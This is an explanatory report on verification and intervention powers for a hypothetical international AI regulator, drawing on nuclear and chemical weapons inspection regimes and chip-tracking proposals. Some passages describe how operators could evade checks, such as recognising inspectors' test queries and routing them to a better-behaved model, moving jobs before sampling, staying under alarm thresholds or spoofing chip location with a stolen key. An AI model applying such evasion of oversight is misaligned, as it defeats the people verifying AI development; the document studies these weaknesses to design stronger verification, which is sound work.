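# Monitoring and Intervention Powers for an International AI Regulator, and How AI Systems Can Be Inspected Across Borders

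## What an international AI regulator would have to check

An international AI regulator would be a body that states create, by treaty or through an organisation such as the United Nations, to monitor how companies and governments develop and use artificial intelligence and to intervene when they break agreed rules. No such agency exists. Proposals for one usually borrow from the inspectorates that check nuclear and chemical materials, and they meet the same political objections about sovereignty and secrecy. They also have a difficulty of their own, because much of what the agency would need to examine is not a material.

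The usual argument for an international agency is that governments do not trust each other. A government that restricts its own AI companies gains little if a rival does not do the same, and it may lose ground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other. Verification means checking that a party's statements are true and that it keeps a rule. It draws on monitoring, which is the continuous or repeated collection of information, and on inspection, which is a bounded examination of a site, a computer system or a model. Intervention is separate from verification and covers any binding step that changes what an operator does, from a demand for documents to a shutdown. An agency that verifies well might still have no power to intervene.

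### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI system has five parts. The chips are processors built for AI work, and thousands of them fill the data centres where developers train large models. The data are the text, images and other examples that a model learns from. The code defines the model's structure and how it is trained. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often hundreds of billions or more, which the developer stores as files. The code and weights together make up the model. The service is what a company builds around the model, and it includes the website or programming interface that users connect to, the standing instructions sent with every request, the filters that block some inputs and outputs, any tools the model can operate, and the logs.

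Of these, only the chips and the buildings, power lines and cooling plant that serve them are physical. They sit in one place, and an inspector can count them. Everything else is a file, or software that runs on chips somewhere.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case on how compute, the processing capacity that AI needs, differs from data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while compute is scarce and bulky by comparison, and a state can restrict who gets it. The amount of compute used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. An agency that started from the hardware would therefore have relatively few places to check.

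### One system from training to use

Suppose a developer with its head office in one country rents a data centre in another. Evidence of the project exists before training starts, because the chip manufacturer, the shipper and the data centre's owner all hold records of the chips, and neighbours can see the construction work and the new power lines. Preparing the data and writing the code leave much less evidence, because a team can do most of that work on ordinary office computers.

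The regulator would next have to check the training run. Ten thousand H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit for comparing AI hardware), running at 40 per cent of their peak speed for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Activity on that scale is hard to hide from the company that owns the data centre, which can see who the customer is, how many chips it uses, for how long and with how much electricity. But the owner may not know what the chips are calculating.

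After the training run ends, very little of the project remains visible. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The developer trains it further so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests, and then tests it. Outsiders can take part in the testing if the developer gives them access. An agency with a rule about testing before release would have to act at this stage.

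Developers can release a model in hosted or open-weight form. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can log what users ask and can withdraw the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, and after that nobody has a list of who is running it or what they have changed. In both cases, the rest of the world mostly sees only the consequences of a model's use, so a bank that has been hacked may never learn which model the hackers used.

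The Scientific Advisory Board lists what outsiders could verify today or in the near future: how much compute a developer has and how it divides that between training and inference (running a finished model to get outputs), where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared testing procedures. The first two items concern hardware, but checking the training data and testing procedures depends on the developer's own records, and so requires some way to detect false ones.

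### Four obstacles to inspection

A nuclear inspector can use the seal on a drum of uranium to confirm where the uranium is, but a model's weights can be copied while the original stays in place. Over a ten-gigabit connection, copying the two-terabyte file in the example to another continent takes less than half an hour. An inspector can confirm that a file is on a particular server but not that no other copies exist, so a regulator that orders a model deleted must largely trust the holder to comply. People who obtain a copy can also alter it. A short round of extra training, known as fine-tuning, can remove a model's safeguards, which is one reason Baker and colleagues think inspectors may want a model's training history as well as its test results.

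Reading the code does not help much either. An auditor can work out what a payroll program will do by reading it line by line, but a language model's code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on what those numbers are. Interpretability researchers try to explain that behaviour from the inside, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges their techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's workings to another party, and adds that developers themselves struggle to verify many properties of their own models. The inspector therefore has to run the model and observe it, which yields only a sample of its behaviour, and the operator may be able to influence that sample. Baker and colleagues note that a dishonest company might recognise an inspector's questions by their wording or network address and fake the answers, for instance by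 passing the questions to a better-behaved model, though they think telling tests from ordinary traffic may be difficult. Testing the public product also misses models that a company or government runs only for itself.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date quickly, because it applies to one configuration and operators change configurations constantly. A provider can replace a model's weights overnight without renaming the product, rewrite the standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool. Adding a tool does not change the weights, but a model that could previously only write a program for breaking into a computer may then be able to run it. An agency would have to decide which changes cancel an earlier approval, and it would need a way to learn that a change had happened.

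Finally, AI services cross borders. The international lawyer Jianyun Huang observes in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that a company can train a model in Silicon Valley and deploy it in Nairobi within seconds. If anything, this understates the problem for a hosted model, because the user in Nairobi sends requests to a server abroad and the weights never enter Kenya. If something goes wrong, Kenyan authorities have to deal with the harm, but the hardware, logs and staff are all in the host state (the country where the data centre or developer operates), whose government may see no reason to act. The Scientific Advisory Board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that depend on where chips are.

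This affects small states most. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to have a "kill switch" that would cut off access to a foreign laboratory's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News Service report, she thinks the switch has to be a condition of the sale. It would protect Barbados from a service it buys, but not from a copy of the weights that an attacker runs elsewhere.

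### Declared and undeclared activity

Most schemes for checking begin with a declaration, in which a state or company states what it has and does. Baker and colleagues divide the checks that follow into those that test whether declared activity follows the rules and those that look for undeclared activity.

For declared activity, the agency would first have to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced the way the developer claims, because otherwise it might be examining a decoy. It would then check whether the model has the properties that the rule requires, such as a score below some threshold on a test of dangerous knowledge.

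To find undeclared activity, the agency would start with the data centres it already knows about and compare the computing time available at each with the amount declared. Ten thousand chips running for ninety days supply 21.6 million chip-hours. If the declared training run accounts for 15 million of them, the agency needs to find out what happened to the other 6.6 million. This comparison doesn't cover chips the agency doesn't know about, so the agency would also have to check that no one has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips spread over many small sites.

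These tasks depend on each other. An agency might catch a false training record, a forbidden model or a misused data centre nine times in ten, but a hidden data centre only two times in ten. A government set on cheating would then build the hidden data centre, so the agency's real chance of catching that government would be two in ten. Baker and colleagues reason in this way, but note that a violator might instead combine small breaches in several places. Extra effort on testing declared models is therefore worth little while the search for undeclared ones is weak.

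Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only large-scale work, which they define as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. This threshold keeps inspectors away from small computing clusters and personal machines, and it limits the scope for government overreach. It also excludes small-scale use of AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes far fewer, and they concede that it is unclear whether use has to be large-scale to be dangerous. The threshold also makes checks less precise. They think an agency could verify a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because secretly training on the remainder may take little computing.

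### What kind of rule

How much of this an agency needs depends on which rules states ask it to enforce. Four kinds come up repeatedly, and checking compliance with each requires quite different evidence.

| Rule | What the agency has to establish | How a breach could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on training, such as a maximum number of FLOP | How many chips worked, for how long, and on what | The developer uses undeclared chips, or reports one large run as several small ones |
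| A required test before release | That the test was sound, and that the model on sale is the one the testers saw | The developer swaps the model afterwards, or uses it internally without ever releasing it |
| A ban on a use | What particular users do with a model | A user runs a private copy on a few chips, or splits a task into requests that look harmless |
| A duty to report | That reports are true and complete | The company stays silent, and it holds most of the evidence |

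The limit on training is the closest to traditional arms control because it depends on how many chips run and for how long. At the rate in the earlier example, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow ten thousand H100s to run for about 290 days. A ban on a use is the furthest from arms control. The same weights can help a pharmacist or someone planning a poisoning, so the agency, or the provider on its behalf, would have to look at what people type. Reporting duties need the least institutional setup to start. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks that notice before granting access to the chips.

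An agency may verify that a developer complied with a rule even though the rule fails to serve its purpose. The agency could prove that a developer stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP, while better algorithms allowed that developer to build the kind of model the rule's drafters had feared. A model could also pass a test for help with biological weapons because the test was poor. Baker and colleagues say that whether a technical rule serves its purpose needs a separate analysis, which they do not attempt, and they describe existing tests of both risks and safeguards as limited. Even a perfect test would achieve nothing if the agency could not run it without exposing the developer's secrets, or did not know that the model existed.

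### What exists in December 2026

The European Union has legal powers over AI companies that serve its market. At the global level, the UN has two AI bodies, but neither can carry out inspections. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances*.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) describes the panel's task as closing gaps in knowledge and assessing AI's real impacts. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* quotes the panel's June 2026 warning that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The panel has no right to enter a data centre or to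 make a company hand over a model.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reported that its purpose was to discuss how to set rules, not to produce a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

China proposed an international AI organisation in July 2025. Huang's design for such an organisation, published on Völkerrechtsblog, is a treaty body that would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang would limit it to civil uses and leave military AI to other treaties, so it would not cover some of the most worrying systems.

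The most prominent recent call came from Guterres on 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. In remarks published as *Global Call for Urgent Action* (2026), he urged member states to draw up, "within the next year", a multilateral framework for managing AI risk that would include all countries, rest on agreed principles and have independent, credible oversight. The UN News Service report in allAfrica gives a milder wording from the same occasion, a call to "begin discussions" on such a framework. The difference matters because a year is enough time to begin discussions but very little time to agree on an inspectorate. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

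Of the four kinds of rule, the Bridgetown proposal emphasises testing and reporting. Guterres asked for common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. In his published remarks, he did not mention a limit on training, access to data centres or penalties, and he did not specify who would carry out the oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so the one-year timetable now depends on the member states and a new Secretary-General.

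## Declarations, site visits and challenge inspections in existing treaties

States have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that governments destroy their chemical weapons and do not make more. The test-ban organisation in Vienna runs sensors that would detect a nuclear explosion, but it cannot yet inspect suspected test sites because its 1996 treaty has never entered into force.

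The IAEA and the OPCW are modest organisations. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW's inspectorate has about 100 people, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

### Declarations and accounts

Nuclear inspections start with declarations by the state. Under the model safeguards agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, a state must keep accounts of its nuclear material, report its stocks and every change in them to the IAEA, and describe its plants. Under IAEA guidance, governments should submit a first outline of a plant as soon as they decide to build it, and a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, which gives inspectors time to plan their cameras and measuring points. Governments must also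 immediately report any decision to modify a plant.

Inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Suppose a plant held 500 kilograms of plutonium at the last count and has since received 120 and shipped 100, so the books should show 520. If a new count finds 518, two kilograms are unaccounted for. The IAEA reports that figure with its margin of error because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly. If the measurements could be off by three kilograms, a gap of two may be only measurement error.

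The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists. According to the treaty text published by the OPCW, a state declares its relevant chemicals and factories within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, and again every year. Chemicals on the strictest list are subject to systematic inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments. For the other two lists, inspectors rely on reported data and visits.

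All of this covers only what a state chooses to declare, and both organisations have found that declarations can leave out a great deal. In *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, recalled that the extent of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme became known only at the end of the Gulf War in 1991. In March 2026, the UN disarmament official Adedeji Ebo told the Security Council that the OPCW had information on more than a hundred sites in Syria, beyond those the previous government declared, that may have played a part in its chemical weapons programme (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

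The IAEA's member states responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, which they approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. It also has to open more places to inspectors, who may ask to take environmental samples at any location they specify. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice period as at least 24 hours in general and two hours for some inspections at declared nuclear facilities. The IAEA may not check the wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs some reason to pick a place. Each state also decides whether to join, and can later stop applying the protocol. Iran, which had been applying its protocol provisionally,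 stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's instructions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Routine visits and instruments

The IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice at most other sites. It can make some routine visits unannounced, on the principle of random sampling. Inspectors read the records and take their own measurements, but they may go only to the "strategic points" agreed for that plant. The host state can send officials to accompany them, provided this doesn't delay the work, and it can reject an individual inspector.

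The model agreement also caps routine inspections. Each reactor can receive at most a sixth of a person-year of inspection annually, or about two months of one inspector's time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual limit is 30 person-days times the square root of the kilograms it holds or processes in a year, with a minimum limit for small plants. This allows 600 person-days for 400 kilograms and 1,200 for 1,600 kilograms, so the limit only doubles when the amount of material quadruples. The caps reassure hosts that the IAEA will not single them out.

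Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. An inspector who has counted the drums in a store can seal the door, then check the seal and the camera footage on the next visit instead of counting again. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly provides for instruments in closed weapons factories, to confirm that the factories stay closed until the state destroys them.

The test-ban system relies mainly on instruments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in its network, which measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. Under Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), the host states own and run the stations, but the treaty's organisation has authority over the network and must give every party all the data, raw and processed. A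 small country can therefore study a suspicious tremor without owning a satellite. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps what it learns confidential. An AI agency would probably have to do the same, since detailed readings from a data centre could reveal to competitors what a company is building.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can't examine every item at a large site, so they sample. Suppose that a share p of the items breaks the rules and that inspectors pick items at random. Each pick lands on a compliant item with probability 1 − p, so n picks in a row all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If inspectors want to find at least one violation with confidence c, they need that probability to fall to 1 − c, which gives:

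n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of items are in violation, inspectors need about 300 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Three hundred checks work as well among a million chips as among 10,000. A very small site needs fewer because inspectors do not check the same item twice.

This result somewhat understates the difficulty of inspection, because a violator usually needs a certain number of chips rather than a certain percentage of a site's chips. If 1,000 chips are misused at a site with 10,000, they make up 10 per cent of the total, and 29 checks would probably find one. At a site with a million chips, they make up 0.1 per cent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only half, the 1 per cent case takes about 600 checks.

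Extra checks may not help at all if the sample isn't random, either because the host picked it or because inspectors took all 300 chips from the same room. They also may not help if the operator can move the violation. An operator who learns an hour ahead which chips the inspectors have chosen, and can shift a job onto other chips, will pass every time. In a uranium store, seals prevent the operator from moving material in this way. For computing, the agency would need records of past activity that the operator could not alter, so that inspectors could draw their sample after the activity had taken place.

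### Visits on suspicion

All three systems have a procedure for suspected breaches that routine checks have not settled. They differ most in who can start a visit and who can stop it.

| | Who can ask | What can stop it | Warning to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA itself | The host's refusal, unless the IAEA's Board finds the matter essential and urgent | The IAEA consults the host first |
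| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any party | A three-quarters vote of the Executive Council against it, within 12 hours | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | Any party | Fewer than 30 votes in favour in the Executive Council, within 96 hours | The host learns of the request within six hours, and inspectors arrive within six days |

The voting rules determine which side an abstention helps. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to block it, so a member that abstains helps the accuser. Members can block an inspection only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. An abstention helps the accused under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because an inspection needs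 30 votes in favour from that treaty's council. A government whose allies would rather abstain than openly defend it would therefore prefer the test-ban rule.

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover any place on a party's territory, declared or not. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable, which starts when inspectors arrive at an agreed airport or border crossing. Within 12 hours, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. Within 24 hours, it must accept the accusing state's proposed site boundary or suggest another, and within 36 it must bring the team there. If they still disagree after another 72 hours, the host's boundary stands. The host must let inspectors inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The process is much faster at declared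 sites, where inspectors must reach the boundary within about a day and, at most of them, the briefing can take up to three hours. A challenge inspection may last up to 84 hours once it begins, unless the host agrees to more.

Once inside, the team works under managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the inspection's purpose. Kohen, Rivers and Gilbert, in *Managed Access*, trace the term in arms control to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host may clear papers off desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed substance. It may also limit inspectors to a fraction of the buildings, such as a fifth, if the inspectors choose which ones. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is irrelevant, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into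 a room from the doorway.

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Yet no state appears to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997, although the OPCW (2025) still reports to its members on its readiness to carry one out. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to states' political reluctance to accuse a government backed by a great power. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The right to request an inspection may still have deterred violations, but there's no good way to tell.

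Instead, inspectors use a slower process that depends on consent. When undeclared items turned up at a Syrian military base, some of which could count as chemical weapons, the OPCW and the new Syrian authorities postponed a visit in 2025 because the area was not safe. The OPCW (2026) reports that it asked Syria to keep the items where they were and that its team visited on 27 January 2026. This process worked because the new government wanted to cooperate.

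### Who decides what the inspectors found

In all three systems, inspectors establish the facts and governments judge them. After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the team reports what it saw and how much access it got. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. The test-ban treaty adds penalties for frivolous requests. The requesting state may have to pay for the preparations, and it can temporarily lose its right to request inspections or to sit on that treaty's own council.

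The IAEA's rule is more useful for AI. Its Board can act without proof that a state diverted material. It only has to find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there was no diversion, after giving the state a reasonable chance to provide reassurance. If a company deleted its files, it might be very hard to prove that it had trained a forbidden model. An unexplained gap in its records would be easier to establish, and under a similar rule that could be enough to refer the matter upwards, ultimately to the UN Security Council.

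### A count of past treaties

In an analysis published through Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties between 1959 and 2015. They sorted the inspectors into three types: those that states send to each other, those who work for a new organisation created by the treaty, and those lent by an existing organisation.

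Institutional inspectors, meaning the staff of an organisation, appear in 47.4 per cent of multilateral cases and 4.9 per cent of bilateral ones. The study's explanation is that two states can inspect each other, but a hundred cannot easily coordinate inspections, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other. The study concludes that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main tool and site visits as a fallback.

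The conclusion is reasonable, but the count supports it only weakly. With 99 mechanisms, 4.9 per cent of the bilateral ones can be four cases at most, so reclassifying one or two would change the ratio a lot. Mechanisms in the same treaty also aren't independent. More importantly, the database counts mechanisms as written, so a challenge right that nobody has used counts as much as an IAEA camera that runs every day. It can't show which mechanisms caught cheats, and it leaves out agreements that states never reached because they couldn't think of a way to verify them, which might be the more instructive cases for AI.

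Article IV of the test-ban treaty, which is multilateral, bars parties from interfering with each other's national technical means of verification, the usual term for a state's own surveillance, such as its satellites. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore have a multilateral precedent for protecting such surveillance. The paper reports, however, that every clause of this kind in its data comes from a bilateral treaty, and that a multilateral AI treaty with such protection would be new. Its database may omit the test-ban clause or classify it differently.

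### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Existing treaties already cover dual-use materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects the right to make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, and most of the uranium that the IAEA monitors is fuel for power stations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The existing systems cope with dual use because a diversion leaves a physical trace, either missing material or a change in its composition. A chip that switches from drug research to a forbidden training run stays in its rack and looks the same.

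Past computation is also harder to reconstruct than past nuclear work. The IAEA warns states in its guidance that samples from a building may reveal nuclear work from years earlier. A finished computation leaves an electricity bill and logs that the operator can edit. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort, which would include putting purpose-built verification hardware into data centres. In one respect, chips are easier to inspect than plutonium, because they are separate items that an inspector can count without a margin of error.

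Some existing procedures would hinder AI inspections. Managed access lets a host cover its computers and log them off, which matters little in a chemical inspection but would hide what an AI inspector needs to see. Exit checks at a challenged site apply to vehicles and exempt people on foot, so an employee could carry a model out on a drive, or send it over the network before inspectors arrive. The host also gets 12 hours' warning and then up to 108 hours before it must open the site, which gives it up to five days to delete or move files. An AI agency would need to secure the evidence remotely before its inspectors travelled.

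The rules would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely hold, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Treaties are slow to amend. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to the test-ban treaty, and even its simplified route for technical changes allows 90 days for the council to make a recommendation and another 90 for states to object. An AI treaty would have to leave most technical details to the agency's staff, so governments would be agreeing to inspections without fully knowing in advance what they would involve.

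The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The United States voluntarily opened its civil nuclear plants to inspection, but it may exclude any activity of "direct national security significance", and it alone decides what qualifies. This arrangement was workable because the main aim was to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agency would mostly need to inspect the United States and China, where the leading developers are, so the same exclusion could prevent it from inspecting much of what it was set up to check.

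### Automatic triggers

States are reluctant to accuse each other, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies in computing activity should trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. A global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any readings companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a state asked or when something looked odd.

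False alarms would then force visits too. Suppose the network runs one automated test a day on each of 1,000 data centres, and each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm. That makes one false alarm a day on average, or 365 a year. If each visit occupied five inspectors for a week, the agency would need roughly 40 inspectors for false alarms alone. If there were two real violations a year, more than 99 per cent of visits would find nothing, and hosts would soon lose patience. A stricter trigger would cut false alarms but miss more violations, and operators who worked out the threshold could stay just below it. The proposal largely depends on how the triggers are calibrated, but it leaves that to later work.

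Under the test-ban treaty, an alarm from the sensor network does not automatically trigger an inspection. A state has to request one, the suspected state gets up to 72 hours to explain, and the council votes. The IAEA takes a middle course between automatic and state-requested inspections, since its staff can request access under the Additional Protocol without waiting for a government to make an accusation. An AI agency could combine automatic alarms with staff discretion. An alarm would automatically require the operator to preserve its records and explain itself within a day or so, and agency staff would decide whether the explanation made a visit unnecessary. Many false alarms would then lead to some paperwork for the operator instead of an inspection. The staff would need protection from political pressure, since they would be making the accusations that governments have avoided.

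## Finding chips and data centres that nobody has declared

An automatic alarm can only go off at a data centre that the agency already monitors. To find the others, the agency would mostly have to look for hardware, the only physical part of an AI system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the amount of computing is also a rough guide to how capable a model will be.

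Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks. The agency has to prevent violations on monitored chips, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find chips that are already hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. The agency could find a hidden site only through outside signs, such as heat, power use or leaks from staff, and a small site produces fewer of them.

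They also compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. By their count, seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, six satellite surveillance, and five whistleblower protection. Two proposals, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, contain no method of finding hidden sites, although both set hard limits on training.

### Following chips from the factory

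The register would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location. The easiest place to start would be the factory, because very few companies can make these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 relevant factories. The agency could record serial numbers there and follow each chip through testing and packaging to the data centre.

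Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to keep track of new chips for now. If a factory refused to take part, the parties could halt its production. Secret factories aren't yet realistic, because frontier chips need such large and complex plants. But Koopmanschap and Barten are judging only technical feasibility. The register would also need political support from the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and China, which makes its own AI chips. It would need Taiwan's support too, but Taiwan is not a UN member and could not simply sign a UN treaty.

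Tracking gets harder once chips are on sale. Nvidia sells some directly, some through companies that build servers, and some through distributors that supply a large, scattered network of resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), US export rules hold Nvidia and the server builders responsible for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips. However, they must ask questions when they see warning signs.

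The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how little this can reveal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House members for 11 hours on 1 December 2026. According to the Republican majority's summary, reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or what checks it had made. Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. US investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records only a month before the interview. With a register, they would already have had them. Two days after the interview, Huang told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

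Public information would fill much of the register, at least for ownership. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from sellers' disclosures, analysts' figures and companies' capital spending. By its estimate, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If all of these were H100s, they would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

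Locating the chips is much harder. Epoch AI has traced only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips (15 per cent) to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. It also estimates ownership, largely by dividing up sellers' revenue, so its figures contain no serial numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, but they presumably still appear in the data under whoever bought them first.

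Customs and bank records can help find undeclared chips and data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for places that import far more AI hardware than their declared data centres need, and having banks flag large or unusual purchases. Ansari considers trade-data analysis usable today. It can identify countries that smuggled goods pass through, but the agency would need the cooperation of customs offices and banks in those countries, which may profit from the trade. Smugglers can also buy through shell companies, and a state that makes its own chips leaves no import record.

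### Checking that chips are where the register puts them

A register of chips goes out of date when someone moves one. Avellar and Grunewald review ten checks that the United States could introduce for exported chips within about a year, and suggest that the same checks could later support an international agreement. They rated the checks using their own judgement, not results from trials.

| Check | How ready it is | How reliably it would detect a violation |
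|---|---|---|
| Tracing a sample of chips through shipping documents | Similar checks exist | Low |
| On-site inspection | In use | High |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Live video tour that an auditor directs | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Demand to send in a particular chip at short notice | New | High |
| Location check by signal delay | New | High |
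| Thorough checks on customers | In use | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Comparing a customer's stated use with its business | Similar checks exist | Low |
| Audits of how much compute cloud companies supply | New | Medium |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away.

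A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be congested or the owner may have added a delay. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator with fast private fibre could make a chip seem closer than it is, though this should work only if the agency bases its limit on ordinary internet speeds instead of the physical maximum. A stolen key or a hacked server is more serious. Whoever extracts the key can reply from anywhere. The check can't reach a chip in a crate or on an isolated network, so the agency would learn that a registered chip had gone silent, but not where it was.

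The technology is cheap by the standards of the industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell, a later generation of chips. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. An agency would probably need its own servers, because China has little reason to trust measurements taken by an American company.

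Short-notice returns need less technology. The owner gets a serial number and has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby embassy, which is too little time to bring it back easily from another country. The agency needs fewer requests if it knows where to look. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of 20 million chips, the sampling formula for inspections shows that the agency would need about 6,000 random requests to have a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. If it already suspected that all 10,000 came from a country with 200,000 registered chips, it would need about 60 requests there.

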